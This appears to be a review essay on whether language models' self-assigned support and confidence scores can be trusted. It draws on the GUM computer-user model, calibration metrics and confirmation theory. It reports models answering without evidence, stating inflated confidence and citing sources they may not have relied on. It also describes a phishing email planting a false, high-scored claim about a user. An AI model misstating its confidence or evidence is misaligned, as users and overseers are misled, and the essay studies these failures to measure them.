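# Asking a language model how well observations support its own claims, and whether the scores can be trusted

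## What it means for a model to rate the evidence for its own claims

Large language models can draw conclusions from records such as screenshots, emails or retrieved documents, and some systems also have the model score how well the records support each conclusion. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows what a person does on a computer. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the model infers that the user is invited and needs to buy or rent a suit. The invitation claim, which can be read directly from the screen, gets a score of 1.0. The claim about the suit, which appears nowhere on the screen, gets 0.4.

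The invitation is an observation, meaning a record the model receives rather than something it infers. The two statements are claims, which Shaikh and colleagues call propositions. The numbers are support scores, which grade how well the available observations back a claim. Directness is how few inferential steps separate an observation from a claim. Being invited is one step from the invitation, while needing to rent a suit is at least three, since the user must intend to go, the dress code must call for a suit, and the user must not own one.

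Directness and strength of support often occur together, but they are different properties. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes is very well supported, but indirectly, because it takes addition and the background knowledge that these three films make up the trilogy. An open browser tab is only one step away from "the user read this page", but it is weak evidence for it. If a prompt asks for a single number, it is unclear which of the two properties the number measures.

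### Support, truth, confidence and reliance

It is easy to confuse four questions about a claim: whether the observations support it, whether it is true, how sure the model is of it, and whether the model relied on the evidence it cites. In the wedding system, the model produces a support score, the software stores it as a confidence, and the researchers tested it against users' verdicts on whether the claims were accurate. One number was thus used to answer the first three questions, which is harmless only as long as the answers are correlated.

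Under a simple test from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s." The test deliberately leaves factual accuracy to other measures, such as the quality of the source, because evidence can support a false claim, as an invitation delivered to the wrong address does. Probability theory has a more formal account, in which an observation supports a claim by making it more probable.

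The reverse case, a true claim without support, is common enough to measure. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B small artificial tables with one decisive field marked as not supplied. The instructions stated that missing meant unknown, and one tool call would have filled the gap. In 21 of 64 such cases, the model gave a definite answer anyway. Eleven of those answers were right by accident and ten were wrong. *EviDial* (2026) reports that about four in five correct depression predictions lacked evidential support. However, the reference annotations judged the evidence insufficient in 82.8% of cases, so the pattern may come from the labels in the data more than from how the models used evidence.

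Stated confidence is a probability or grade that the model writes when asked, usually about its own answer. It can be too high or too low compared with the model's actual accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had several models read values off images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8 out of 100, but it got 84.3% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5's averaged 89.3, and it got 97.1% right.

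A model's confidence can also differ from how well its observations support a claim. *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a distance from several sensors. Without the range sensor, the remaining readings may no longer distinguish the possible distances, but a stored map may still favour one answer, so the model can stay confident. This is an argument from an example, without a measured rate, but it shows that high confidence alone doesn't establish that the observations contributed to the answer.

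Reliance is the hardest of the four to see from outside. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The document supports the answer, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from its training and then looked for a matching document. The output would be the same either way.

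To look for this behaviour, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the cited answers of one model, Command-R+, and appended them to other documents. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" gives no reason for a citation, but the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when the model had earlier marked it as relevant but left it uncited. The 57% measures how often a planted phrase drew a citation in a single model that is now old, though it has since circulated as the share of citations that misreport their source.

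Researchers can also test reliance by removing or altering the source. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores the correctness of the answer, the fit of the citations and the influence of each source, which it measures by removing the source to see whether the answer or its citations change. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, instead altered a value in the source, and their own system's answers followed the altered value in all five cases. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can rely on a source and still give a wrong answer, because the source may be wrong. A model can also rely on a source without being confident in the resulting claim. The suit claim scored only 0.4, even though the model would have had no reason to mention a suit without the invitation.

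### Who gives the score, and what for

In self-rating, the model that produced a claim also scores it, often with its own reasoning still in the prompt. A separate judge is a different model, or a fresh call to the same model without the original reasoning. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) used a separate judge, GPT-4o, which received an answer sentence and the passage it cited, and replied "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support" with no explanation. The original reasoning can't influence the rating of a judge that doesn't receive it, but such a judge also can't use context that the passage leaves out.

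That study concerns retrieval with citations, one of the main uses of support scores, in which a model answers from documents it has looked up and cites them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the following year's round of the exercise, which checked each sentence of an answer against its cited document. Another use is user modelling, as in the wedding case, where the score lets an assistant act on well-supported claims and treat the others as tentative.

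Another use is rating the evidence for claims in research reports. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) gives its model judge and its human annotators the same rubric. Both are to judge only how well the evidence supports a claim, ignoring whether the claim is new or important. They are to mark down claims worded more strongly or broadly than the evidence warrants, such as a causal claim based on a correlation. Models can also grade how well the results of a published scientific paper support its conclusions.

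In all of these uses, the scores may be too high for two reasons. First, a model rating its own claims may favor them, because models tend to rate their own output above equally good output by others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this self-preference even when judges worked through explicit criteria. Second, stated confidence tends to be too high, whether or not the rater made the claim.

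Using a separate model as the judge addresses only the concern that a model is rating its own claims. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained fabricated content and gave a confidence level for each verdict. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.18, and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.16. The judges' calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a judge checked on one kind of material may need to be checked again on another.

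### Measuring whether scores are any good

Calibration is how closely scores match outcomes. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated rater scores at 0.8 turn out to be true. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, or supported claims from unsupported ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. The table uses invented scores and outcomes to show two raters scoring the same five claims about the wedding guest.

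| Claim about the user | Outcome | Rater A | Squared error | Rater B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is invited to a wedding | true (1) | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0000 |
| Plans to attend | true (1) | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Needs to rent a suit | false (0) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| Will bring a guest | false (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Is related to the couple | false (0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.6400 |
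| Mean | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.435 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the score for claim i and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Rater A gets 0.06 and rater B gets 0.435. Rater B does worse than a rater who gives every claim 0.5, which would result in a Brier score of 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two true and three false claims make six true-false pairs, and both raters order all six correctly, so both have an AUROC of 1. Rater B is still badly calibrated. Someone who acts on its two highest-scoring claims will choose the two true ones, but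 someone who acts on every claim it scores 0.8 or more will act on all five, including the three false ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bands and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of true claims in each band, weighted by the number of claims. With one band below 0.5 and one above, all of rater B's scores fall in the upper band, where the mean score is 0.90 and the share of true claims is 0.40, so rater B's ECE is 0.50. Rater A's is 0.20. Putting the same scores into a single band lowers rater A's ECE to 0.08. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that ECE is sensitive to the choice of bands and use the Brier score as their main measure.

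ECE also doesn't measure whether scores help in choosing between claims, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. A rater who gives every claim the overall success rate, here 0.4, has a perfect ECE of zero, but an AUROC of 0.5 because the scores are all the same.

Rater B has real counterparts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. Across the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, and the model resolved nine (10.3%). The Brier score was 0.351, again worse than writing 0.5 throughout, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved four of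 the 17 problems it scored at 0.75 or above and five of the other 70. These probabilities are forecasts of the model's own success rather than support scores, and nine successes are few for estimating an AUROC, so the study illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how often support scores follow it.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a study of agents that draw conclusions about land change from satellite images, comes closer, because the agents state their confidence in conclusions drawn from supplied evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separated right from wrong conclusions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, but when right, Opus 5.5 stated an average confidence of 0.72 and Astra 0.87. Gemini 3 Flash stated a confidence of 0.9 or more in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Opus 5.5 went that high in only 1.9% of its runs and was right every time. A cut-off of 0.9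 would therefore accept most of Gemini 3 Flash's conclusions and almost none of Opus 5.5's.

Models tend to report high confidence, but there are exceptions. Wang and colleagues found that three small open models gave fewer than 5% of their responses a confidence score below 0.5. But when ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on four types of multiple-choice question, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four.

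The Brier score, ECE and AUROC all compare ratings with an outcome, and for support scores the choice of outcome matters because a rater can judge support perfectly and still score badly against truth. For example, 11 of Bronder's 21 unsupported answers happened to be true. A rater who correctly gave all 21 a 0 for support would have a Brier score of 11/21, or 0.52, against truth. Lower is better, and a rater who gave every answer 0.5 would score 0.25.

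The alternative is to have people judge support directly and compare their labels with the model's. When one label is much more common than the other, raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose a person and a model each mark 90 of 100 claims as supported and agree on 90 claims in all. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance, 0.90 − 0.82, by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, 1 − 0.82, which gives 0.44. Upadhyay and colleagues use this measure to compare automatic labels with human ones.

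## A system that rates its own inferences about a computer user

The wedding example comes from the General User Model (GUM), a system built by Shaikh and colleagues. GUM runs in the background of a person's computer, collects scored claims about that person, and lets other programs search them. The same team built one of those programs, Gumbo, an assistant that offers help without being asked. GUM is a good case study because the team published the prompt that produces the scores and checked the scores with the people the claims describe.

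### From screenshot to scored claim

When the user types or clicks, GUM takes a screenshot. A vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL, transcribes the screen and describes what the user did across up to ten frames. GUM can also take in notifications, files and emails. A privacy filter then has the model predict whether the user would want this information recorded, which is meant to keep out things like banking passwords.

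A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, draws the conclusions. It reads only text, so its observations are Qwen's descriptions of the screen. If Qwen misreads a window, Llama can rate a claim as well supported even though the original screenshot contradicts it, and readers can't detect the error from the score.

Llama writes its reasoning, then the claim, then the score. In the paper's running example, a user switches between a YouTube video and Overleaf, an online editor for academic papers. The reasoning describes the user as distracted by an ice cream recipe, and the claim is that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing". Llama then writes a support score from 1 to 10, with the observation, the reasoning and the claim all in its prompt. This is a strong form of self-rating, because the model grades the evidence just after arguing for the claim. The software rescales the score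 to between 0 and 1, apparently by dividing by ten, since the published examples include 0.4 and 0.8.

Each new claim triggers a search of the existing ones. A word-matching formula called BM25 ranks the old claims by relevance, the software discounts older ones, and Llama sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated. The discount depends on a decay factor α, which Llama also writes. After t days, a claim's relevance is multiplied by exp(−2αt), so with α = 0.6 it keeps 30% of its relevance after one day. The paper is inconsistent about α, because it gives "is a Ph.D. student" a 1.0 on the grounds that the fact lasts, but under the formula a claim with 1.0 fades fastest. The decay factor matters for the support scores because the search determines which earlier evidence Llama sees when it revises them.

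In the revision step, Llama receives the related claims, old and new, with their observations, reasoning and scores, and writes a replacement with a new score. The paper's example merges two claims scored 6, the earlier one about recipes while writing and another that the user messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting, into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", scored 10. Whether two sixes can justify a ten depends partly on how independent the two pieces of evidence are. But the new claim is also broader, and two occasions hardly establish "regularly". Revision can also lower a score, for instance when claims contradict each other. Claims that drop to zero stay in the store, but searches skip them by default.

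### What the scoring prompt asks for

Under the published prompt, which is abridged, the model scores "how much evidence you have to support the generated propositions". It must be conservative and keep in mind that the user may have only glanced at an application on the screen. Scores of 8 to 10 are for "explicit, direct evidence" that the user really engaged with what was on the screen.

These instructions combine the amount of evidence, its directness and the user's engagement, which can conflict. Someone who opens twenty job listings over a week provides a lot of evidence that they want to leave their job, but all of it is indirect. A single message saying "I'm going to quit" is explicit but is very little evidence by volume. The first sentence of the prompt favours the listings and the last favours the message. The prompt also describes only the top of the scale, so the model has to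 determine what separates a 3 from a 6. The paper's own illustrations vary accordingly, with the claim about ice cream recipes while writing scored 6 in the section on revision and 10 in the appendix on scoring.

The engagement rule suits claims about activities, such as reading a document. It is harder to apply to a claim like "P4 is unhappy with their job", because being unhappy doesn't require engaging with any content. GUM inferred this claim about one participant, who said it was correct.

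A conservative support score also can't be read as a probability. If a claim is 95% likely to be true but the transcript contains no explicit, direct evidence for it, a model that follows the prompt should give it at most 7, or 0.7 after rescaling. If many claims are like this, the scores will look underconfident when someone compares them with the truth, even though the model followed the prompt.

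Shaikh and colleagues justify asking for a written number by citing *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), in which Tian and colleagues found that written confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. That result concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. In a footnote, Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is "slightly different", since GUM scores beliefs about a user, and assert that the result generalizes. It may, but a model asked for the capital of Australia can rely on what it learned in training, whereas almost everything it knows about a particular user comes from the transcript.

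### Two studies with users

For the main test, 18 people each exported the last 200 emails from their primary Gmail inbox, including attachments, links and replies. Most participants came from an academic institution, and their median age was 26. Three versions of GUM processed the emails in order. The full version searched for related claims and revised them. The second skipped the search and revised claims using only as many recent ones as fit in the prompt. The third wrote claims from the current email alone, without search, revision or scores.

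Each participant judged 30 claims about themselves as accurate or inaccurate, ten from each version. The researchers picked the claims to cover a range of dates and scores. Participants judged 76.15% of the full version's claims accurate, and its Brier score was 0.17. Without the search, accuracy was 73.28% and the Brier score was 0.36. The third version had an accuracy of 74.41% but no Brier score, because it didn't score its claims. Participants judged every claim with the top score of 10 accurate. When the full version's scores were off, they were mostly too low.

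The three versions were about equally accurate. Shaikh and colleagues note that a system can easily be accurate by making obvious claims, such as that the user is using a computer. When participants ranked the versions, the full version won 62% of its comparisons, compared with 46% and 42% for the others.

In a second study, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and GUM worked from their screens instead of their inboxes. All five knew the authors directly or through an acquaintance, since few strangers would install such a program. They judged 79% of the sampled claims accurate. The Brier score was 0.28, and the errors again came from confidence scores that were too low. Plain facts, such as where someone works, tended to have higher scores, and participants readily accepted them.

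### Are the scores well calibrated?

Shaikh and colleagues call the scores well calibrated in the email study and calibrated in the screen study. One way to check this is to compare their Brier score with that of a rater who knows nothing about individual claims and gives them all the same score. If a share q of the claims is true and every claim gets the score q, the Brier score is q(1 − q). For the email study, that is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. The table also covers the other versions and a rater who gives every claim the maximum score.

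| Study and version | Share judged accurate | Brier score of GUM | Every claim scored at the share accurate | Every claim scored 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, full version | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Email, no search | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Screen | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Lower is better. In the email study, the full version barely beats the constant score, and its margin of error of 0.03 is larger than the difference. In the screen study, GUM's scores, read as probabilities, do considerably worse than the constant. They also do worse than giving every claim full marks, and worse than giving every claim 0.5, which would result in 0.25.

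A constant score of 0.76 for the email claims relies on the answers, because nobody knew beforehand that 76% of them would be accurate. The researchers knew that figure by the time of the screen study, however, and giving every screen claim a 0.76 would have resulted in a Brier score of 0.17, against GUM's 0.28.

A better defence of GUM is that the Brier score penalises scores that are too low overall, even if they rank the claims correctly. The Brier score equals the square of the average gap between scores and outcomes, plus the variance of the individual errors. If the email scores were on average 0.15 too low, raising them all by 0.15 would improve the Brier score from 0.17 to about 0.15, which is more clearly better than the constant. In the screen study, giving every claim a score of 0.45 would produce a Brier score of 0.28, so the low level of the scores could account for most of the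 problem there. An AUROC would show how well the scores separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but the paper doesn't report one. Every claim with the top score was accurate, which is some evidence that the scores do separate them. But if the sample was spread evenly over the ten score levels, only about 18 claims got the top score, which is too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten.

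In the version without the search, false claims would have contributed only 0.27 to the Brier score of 0.36 even if the model had given them all a score of 1.0. The rest must come from true claims with low scores. One possible explanation is that the model, without earlier emails on the same subject, found little support for claims that were right. The large difference between 0.36 and 0.17 is good evidence that giving the model relevant earlier claims improves revised scores. However, the study didn't measure the scores the model first writes, before any revision, because the simplest version of the system had no scores. It therefore doesn't show how well the scoring prompt works on its own.

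The 76% isn't the accuracy of a typical GUM claim, because the researchers selected claims across the range of scores. Suppose claims with high scores are accurate 95% of the time and claims with low scores 57% of the time. A sample with equal numbers of both would be 76% accurate. If four in five of the claims GUM produces have high scores, its real accuracy would be 87%. If most have low scores, it would be below 76%.

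Participants could also see the scores at some point, since the survey asked them about "propositions with high confidence". If they saw the scores while judging the claims, a high score may have made them more inclined to agree.

Above all, participants judged from their own knowledge whether the claims were true, not whether the emails supported them. The model may therefore have been correctly following the conservative prompt when it gave low scores. The survey question closest to asking about support was how accurate the high-confidence claims were "with respect to the context in the email". The reported average accuracy rating, which appears to come from that question, was 6.47 out of 7. But each participant gave only one overall rating, and it didn't cover claims with low scores.

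### The phishing email

One participant in the email study complained that GUM had based a claim on "a phishing email I received rather than my actual email" and had treated its content as the participant's own interest. The participant described the claim as not accurate at all and its confidence as "decently high".

The scoring prompt should have prevented this if Llama had followed it. High scores require the user to actively engage with the content, and receiving an email isn't engagement. The exported data also recorded which emails the participant had read and answered. But the published prompt refers to applications on a screen, and a model might not apply it to an inbox.

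A phishing email can also be explicit. It may thank the recipient for a purchase or congratulate them on joining a scheme, and so directly support a false claim. The support score measures how well the text backs the claim, not whether the text is trustworthy. An attacker who wants to plant a claim in someone's GUM only needs to write the kind of explicit statement that gets a high score under the prompt. Shaikh and colleagues recognise the risk and suggest spam filters, or asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character, but they didn't test either.

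The error can occur without an attacker. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of GUM to people's ChatGPT histories. One participant pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the system took a detail from it to be true of them. Another made a single request, which the system treated as a habit. The system misjudged whom the text described in the first case and generalized too far from the evidence in the second. A support score, as GUM's prompt defines it, would be expected to catch only the second mistake.

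The phishing claim was probably left out of GUM's accuracy figure and Brier score. Shaikh and colleagues had told participants to skip claims that violated their privacy, and treated the skipped claims as privacy complaints. Participants skipped seven of the 180 claims from the full version, and three of those seven came from the participant who reported the phishing email. If all seven had been false and scored 0.8, including them would have raised the Brier score only from 0.17 to about 0.19. An average over 180 claims changes little because of a rare false claim with a high score, even though that kind of claim is the most likely to lead an assistant to do something unwanted.

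### From a score to an interruption

Gumbo turns GUM's claims into suggestions. After inferring that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, it retrieves related claims and has Llama write five suggestions, such as searching for cheap suit rentals there. Gumbo then has to decide which suggestions are worth interrupting the user for.

For this, Shaikh and colleagues use a rule from earlier work by Eric Horvitz, one of GUM's authors. Let P be the probability that the user would find some value in the suggestion. B is the benefit if they do, C_FP is the cost of interrupting with an unwanted suggestion, and C_FN is the cost of staying silent when the user would have wanted help. The expected utility of interrupting is

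P·B − (1 − P)·C_FP,

and the expected utility of staying silent is

−P·C_FN.

Gumbo should interrupt if the first is larger. Moving the terms with P to one side gives P·(B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and therefore

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the benefit is 6, the penalty for a false alarm is 4 and the penalty for a missed opportunity is 3. The threshold is then 4/13, or 0.31, so Gumbo stays silent at P = 0.25 and interrupts at P = 0.35. If the penalty for a false alarm were 8 instead, for example because the user is giving a presentation, the threshold would be 8/17, or 0.47.

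P is a separate score that Llama gives the suggestion in response to another prompt. That prompt includes the claims' support scores, so they can influence P, but no formula connects them. In the paper's example, the relevant claims are that the user is likely going to the wedding (0.8), doesn't own suitable clothes (0.6) and needs to budget (0.5). If the suggestion were useful only when all three are true, and the scores were independent probabilities, P would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, which is below the threshold of 0.31. If the user would welcome a cheap suit regardless of budget, P would be 0.48, and Gumbo would interrupt. Llama has to make this judgement informally. The paper tests the support scores but not P.

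Under this rule, underconfidence and overconfidence can be almost equally bad, although Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence because an overconfident system may wrongly treat its guess about what the user wants as fact. With the numbers above, suppose the true P is 0.5 but Llama writes 0.25. Gumbo stays silent, for an expected utility of −1.5, when interrupting would have yielded 1.0, a loss of 2.5. If the true P is 0.1 but Llama writes 0.35, Gumbo interrupts, for an expected utility of −3.0, when silence would have yielded −0.3, a loss of 2.7. Underconfidence is preferable only if false alarms do more harm than missed opportunities, and the formula already accounts for those harms, so lowering P as well counts the same caution twice.

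Llama also supplies the benefit and the two costs, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest threshold these grades allow is 10/(1 + 10 + 1), or 0.83, so if Llama tends to write a P of 0.9, every suggestion passes, however disruptive it would be. Shaikh and colleagues found that the rule still occasionally let through too many suggestions, and they added a limit of one per minute. They attribute the problem to the rule treating each suggestion in isolation, although a tenth suggestion in the same minute is less welcome than the first. That is plausible, but values of P that are too high would have the same effect.

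Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant, who had received advice on PowerPoint from Gumbo, would have preferred the system to ask when it was unsure, for example about whether they were familiar with the program. A low support score could trigger such a question, and the user's answer would be better evidence than anything on the screen.

### Later systems that score inferences about people

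Researchers have reused GUM's design faster than they have tested its scores. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, an assistant that reuses GUM's claims. Coco's prompt defines confidence only as "1-10 evidence strength" and tells the model not to treat visible content as proof of a lasting preference. Each claim must also cite the observations that directly support it, which makes the score easier for a person to check. But the output format reverses part of GUM's order, so the model writes the claim before the reasoning and rates the strength of the evidence before listing the supporting observations.

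Coco has a model decide whether to interrupt, and adjusts that decision according to how the user reacts, rather than using GUM's formula. Shao and colleagues tested this with ten people for a week. F1, which combines the share of offers that were welcome with the share of wanted moments that the system caught, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. In a separate test on recorded computer tasks, where another model played the users, three small models working from the prompt alone recognised only 8% to 19% of the moments when help was wanted. Gumbo's prompts, by contrast, had let too many suggestions through. It seems that prompting alone can lead to too many or too few interruptions, and that reactions from the actual user help. These results are about timing and don't show whether Coco's evidence scores are any good.

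The study of ChatGPT histories came close to testing the scores. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 people rate 215 inferences about themselves, each of which carried a confidence score. Participants rated 77.2% of them as accurate, close to the 76% and 79% for GUM. This sample isn't representative either, because participants chose half of the inferences and the system added the ones it rated most sensitive. The main analysis relates accuracy to how useful, surprising or uncomfortable people found an inference. For example, participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to have. Comparing the same accuracy ratings with the confidence scores would be a larger test than GUM's email study.

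*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further beyond the evidence than GUM and has no support scores. A model first infers a person's motives from one day of computer use, then draws broader conclusions from its inferences for several days. It concluded, for example, that one participant's productivity tools "signal an intent to work but do not always direct behavior". Nine people gave 174 ratings to these broader claims and to GUM's. On a scale from −3 to 3, GUM's claims averaged 1.72 for accuracy and the broader claims 1.30. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on the test used. The broader claims scored much higher for revealing something important about the person, at 1.17 against −0.37.

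Each of these claims lists its evidence, down to the original observations, but has no score for how well that evidence supports it. Such a score might have helped catch some of the errors. One participant, observed only during spring break, found that the claims described who she was at that moment and not who she was in general. Zhao and colleagues do have a model rate, from 0 to 1, how much a task would benefit from personal knowledge of the user, and their assistant, Dawn, keeps only tasks above 0.75. But that rating measures usefulness, and a claim could score highly on it while being false.

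Another system, *Conf-Profile* (2025), infers attributes such as age, occupation and life stage. Its raw confidence scores were so unevenly distributed that the system sorts them into five bands, with about the same number of cases in each, before applying any cut-off. This spreads the scores out without changing their order. The paper calls the step calibration, but it does not make a score match the share of inferences that are correct.

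*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a user will do next. The system samples 20 predictions and uses agreement among them as its measure of confidence, instead of writing a score. More agreement went with more accuracy, but for prompts in the 90th percentile of confidence, a single prediction matched what the user did only 25.9% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful for ranking predictions but a poor basis for deciding whether to act on them. This design has an advantage over GUM's for testing, because its predictions can be checked against what the user later does rather than against an opinion about a claim.

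*Social-HUMINT* (2026) compared language models' written confidence scores with the judgement of the people they described. The study used the models to profile 14 cybersecurity professionals from their public Facebook and LinkedIn pages, to assess how exposed they were to manipulation. The models rated their confidence in each inference from 0 to 5, and the participants rated their agreement on the same scale. Average confidence was 4.05 and average agreement was 4.73, with confidence lower than agreement in all 13 categories. As with GUM, the models' scores seem too low, but the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Someone who recognises a correct statement about themselves will naturally give it a 5, and 79% of the participants' ratings were 5s. A model that has to infer the same statement has reason to give it a 4.

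The study concludes that the scores are usable as relative indicators of reliability, if not as probabilities. Its category averages offer little support for this. The short biography had the highest confidence, 4.47, but one of the lowest agreement ratings, 4.57. Career trajectory had the lowest confidence, 3.31, and shared the highest agreement rating, 4.86. Across the 13 categories, the correlation between confidence and agreement is about −0.13, or practically none. The scores might still rank individual inferences by reliability within a category, which the averages can't show. The scores seem to reflect how directly an inference could be made more than whether it was true. Confidence was closest to agreement for attributes that the models could read off a profile, and furthest below it for those that required combining several entries.

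## Theory: support, probability and the amount of evidence

"How well is this claim supported?" can mean how probable the claim is given the observations, how much the observations changed its probability, or how much evidence there is in total. Philosophers have long distinguished these meanings in confirmation theory, the study of how evidence bears on hypotheses. The meanings can rank two claims differently, because observations can raise the probability of one claim more and still leave it less probable than the other.

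### Probability and change in probability

The main distinction, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew in 1962, is between the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence and the amount by which new evidence raises that probability. He called the first firmness and the second increase in firmness (Fitelson, *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*). Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, illustrate the difference with an AIDS test. A positive result is evidence of infection because it makes infection more probable, but a false positive may still be the more likely explanation.

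A claim can also remain highly probable despite evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease. The absence of the disease can still be highly probable, even though the test counts against it. If a model scored "the patient doesn't have the disease" at 0.98 and cited the test result as support, the probability would be right, but the model would be treating evidence against the claim as evidence for it.

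The earlier wedding guest example shows how to measure the change. Suppose the invitation raises the probability that this person needs a suit from 0.05 to 0.40. Suppose also that a screenshot raises the probability of "uses a computer" only from 0.99 to 0.995, because someone else may have been at the keyboard.

| Measure | "Needs a suit" | "Uses a computer" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.05 | 0.99 |
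| Probability after | 0.40 | 0.995 |
| Difference | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Likelihood ratio | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Share of remaining doubt removed | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The likelihood ratio is P(e | h) / P(e | not h), the probability of the evidence e if the claim h is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It follows from Bayes' theorem that

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The invitation raises the odds of needing a suit from 0.053 to 0.667, a factor of about 13, so someone who needs a suit is about 13 times as likely to have such an invitation on the screen as someone who doesn't. The screenshot raises the odds of using a computer from 99 to 199, a factor of about 2. By this measure, the claim at 0.40 has much stronger support than the claim at 0.995, which was nearly certain before anyone took a screenshot.

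In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good argued that measures of support should be based on the likelihood ratio. He assumed that the weight of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. He also assumed that the claim's final probability should depend only on this weight and the claim's initial probability. Only measures that rise with the likelihood ratio satisfy both assumptions. Good used the logarithm of the ratio because the logarithms for independent pieces of evidence add up.

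Good objected to the simple difference because it treats unlike changes as equal. Rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1 are both differences of 0.25, but the first triples the odds and the second makes a probable claim certain.

Philosophers still disagree about the best measure. The table's last row divides the rise in probability by the largest possible rise, a measure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. By this measure the screenshot gives the stronger support, because it removes half of the remaining doubt, while the invitation removes 37%. So the less probable claim has the stronger support by the difference and the likelihood ratio, but not by every measure that philosophers defend.

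Hájek and Joyce describe a view, which Joyce holds, that the measures capture complementary notions of support. In their example, a town has 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and the claim is that Ellen, a resident picked at random, isn't Buddhist. Learning either that she is Baptist or that she is Catholic would raise the claim's probability from 0.992 to 1. But the claim depends far more on whether she is Baptist, because learning that she isn't would lower the probability to 0.2, while learning that she isn't Catholic would hardly change it.

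The likelihood ratio is useful for support scores because it separates what the observations contribute from how plausible the claim already was. But an assistant deciding whether to book a suit fitting needs the probability that the claim is true.

### The amount of evidence

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the weight of an argument. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but Keynes held that it always adds weight, because it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's term because "weight of evidence" sometimes means how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, which is close to Good's usage.

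Suppose a model predicts whether a user will accept the next meeting request. One user has accepted one of two requests and another has accepted 50 of 100. A standard estimate, (accepted + 1)/(requests + 2), gives both a probability of 0.5. If each then accepts one more request, the estimate rises to 0.60 for the first user but only to 0.505 for the second. A score of 0.5 based on little evidence is a good reason to look for more evidence or ask the user, while the same score based on a lot of evidence may mean that the user is unpredictable.

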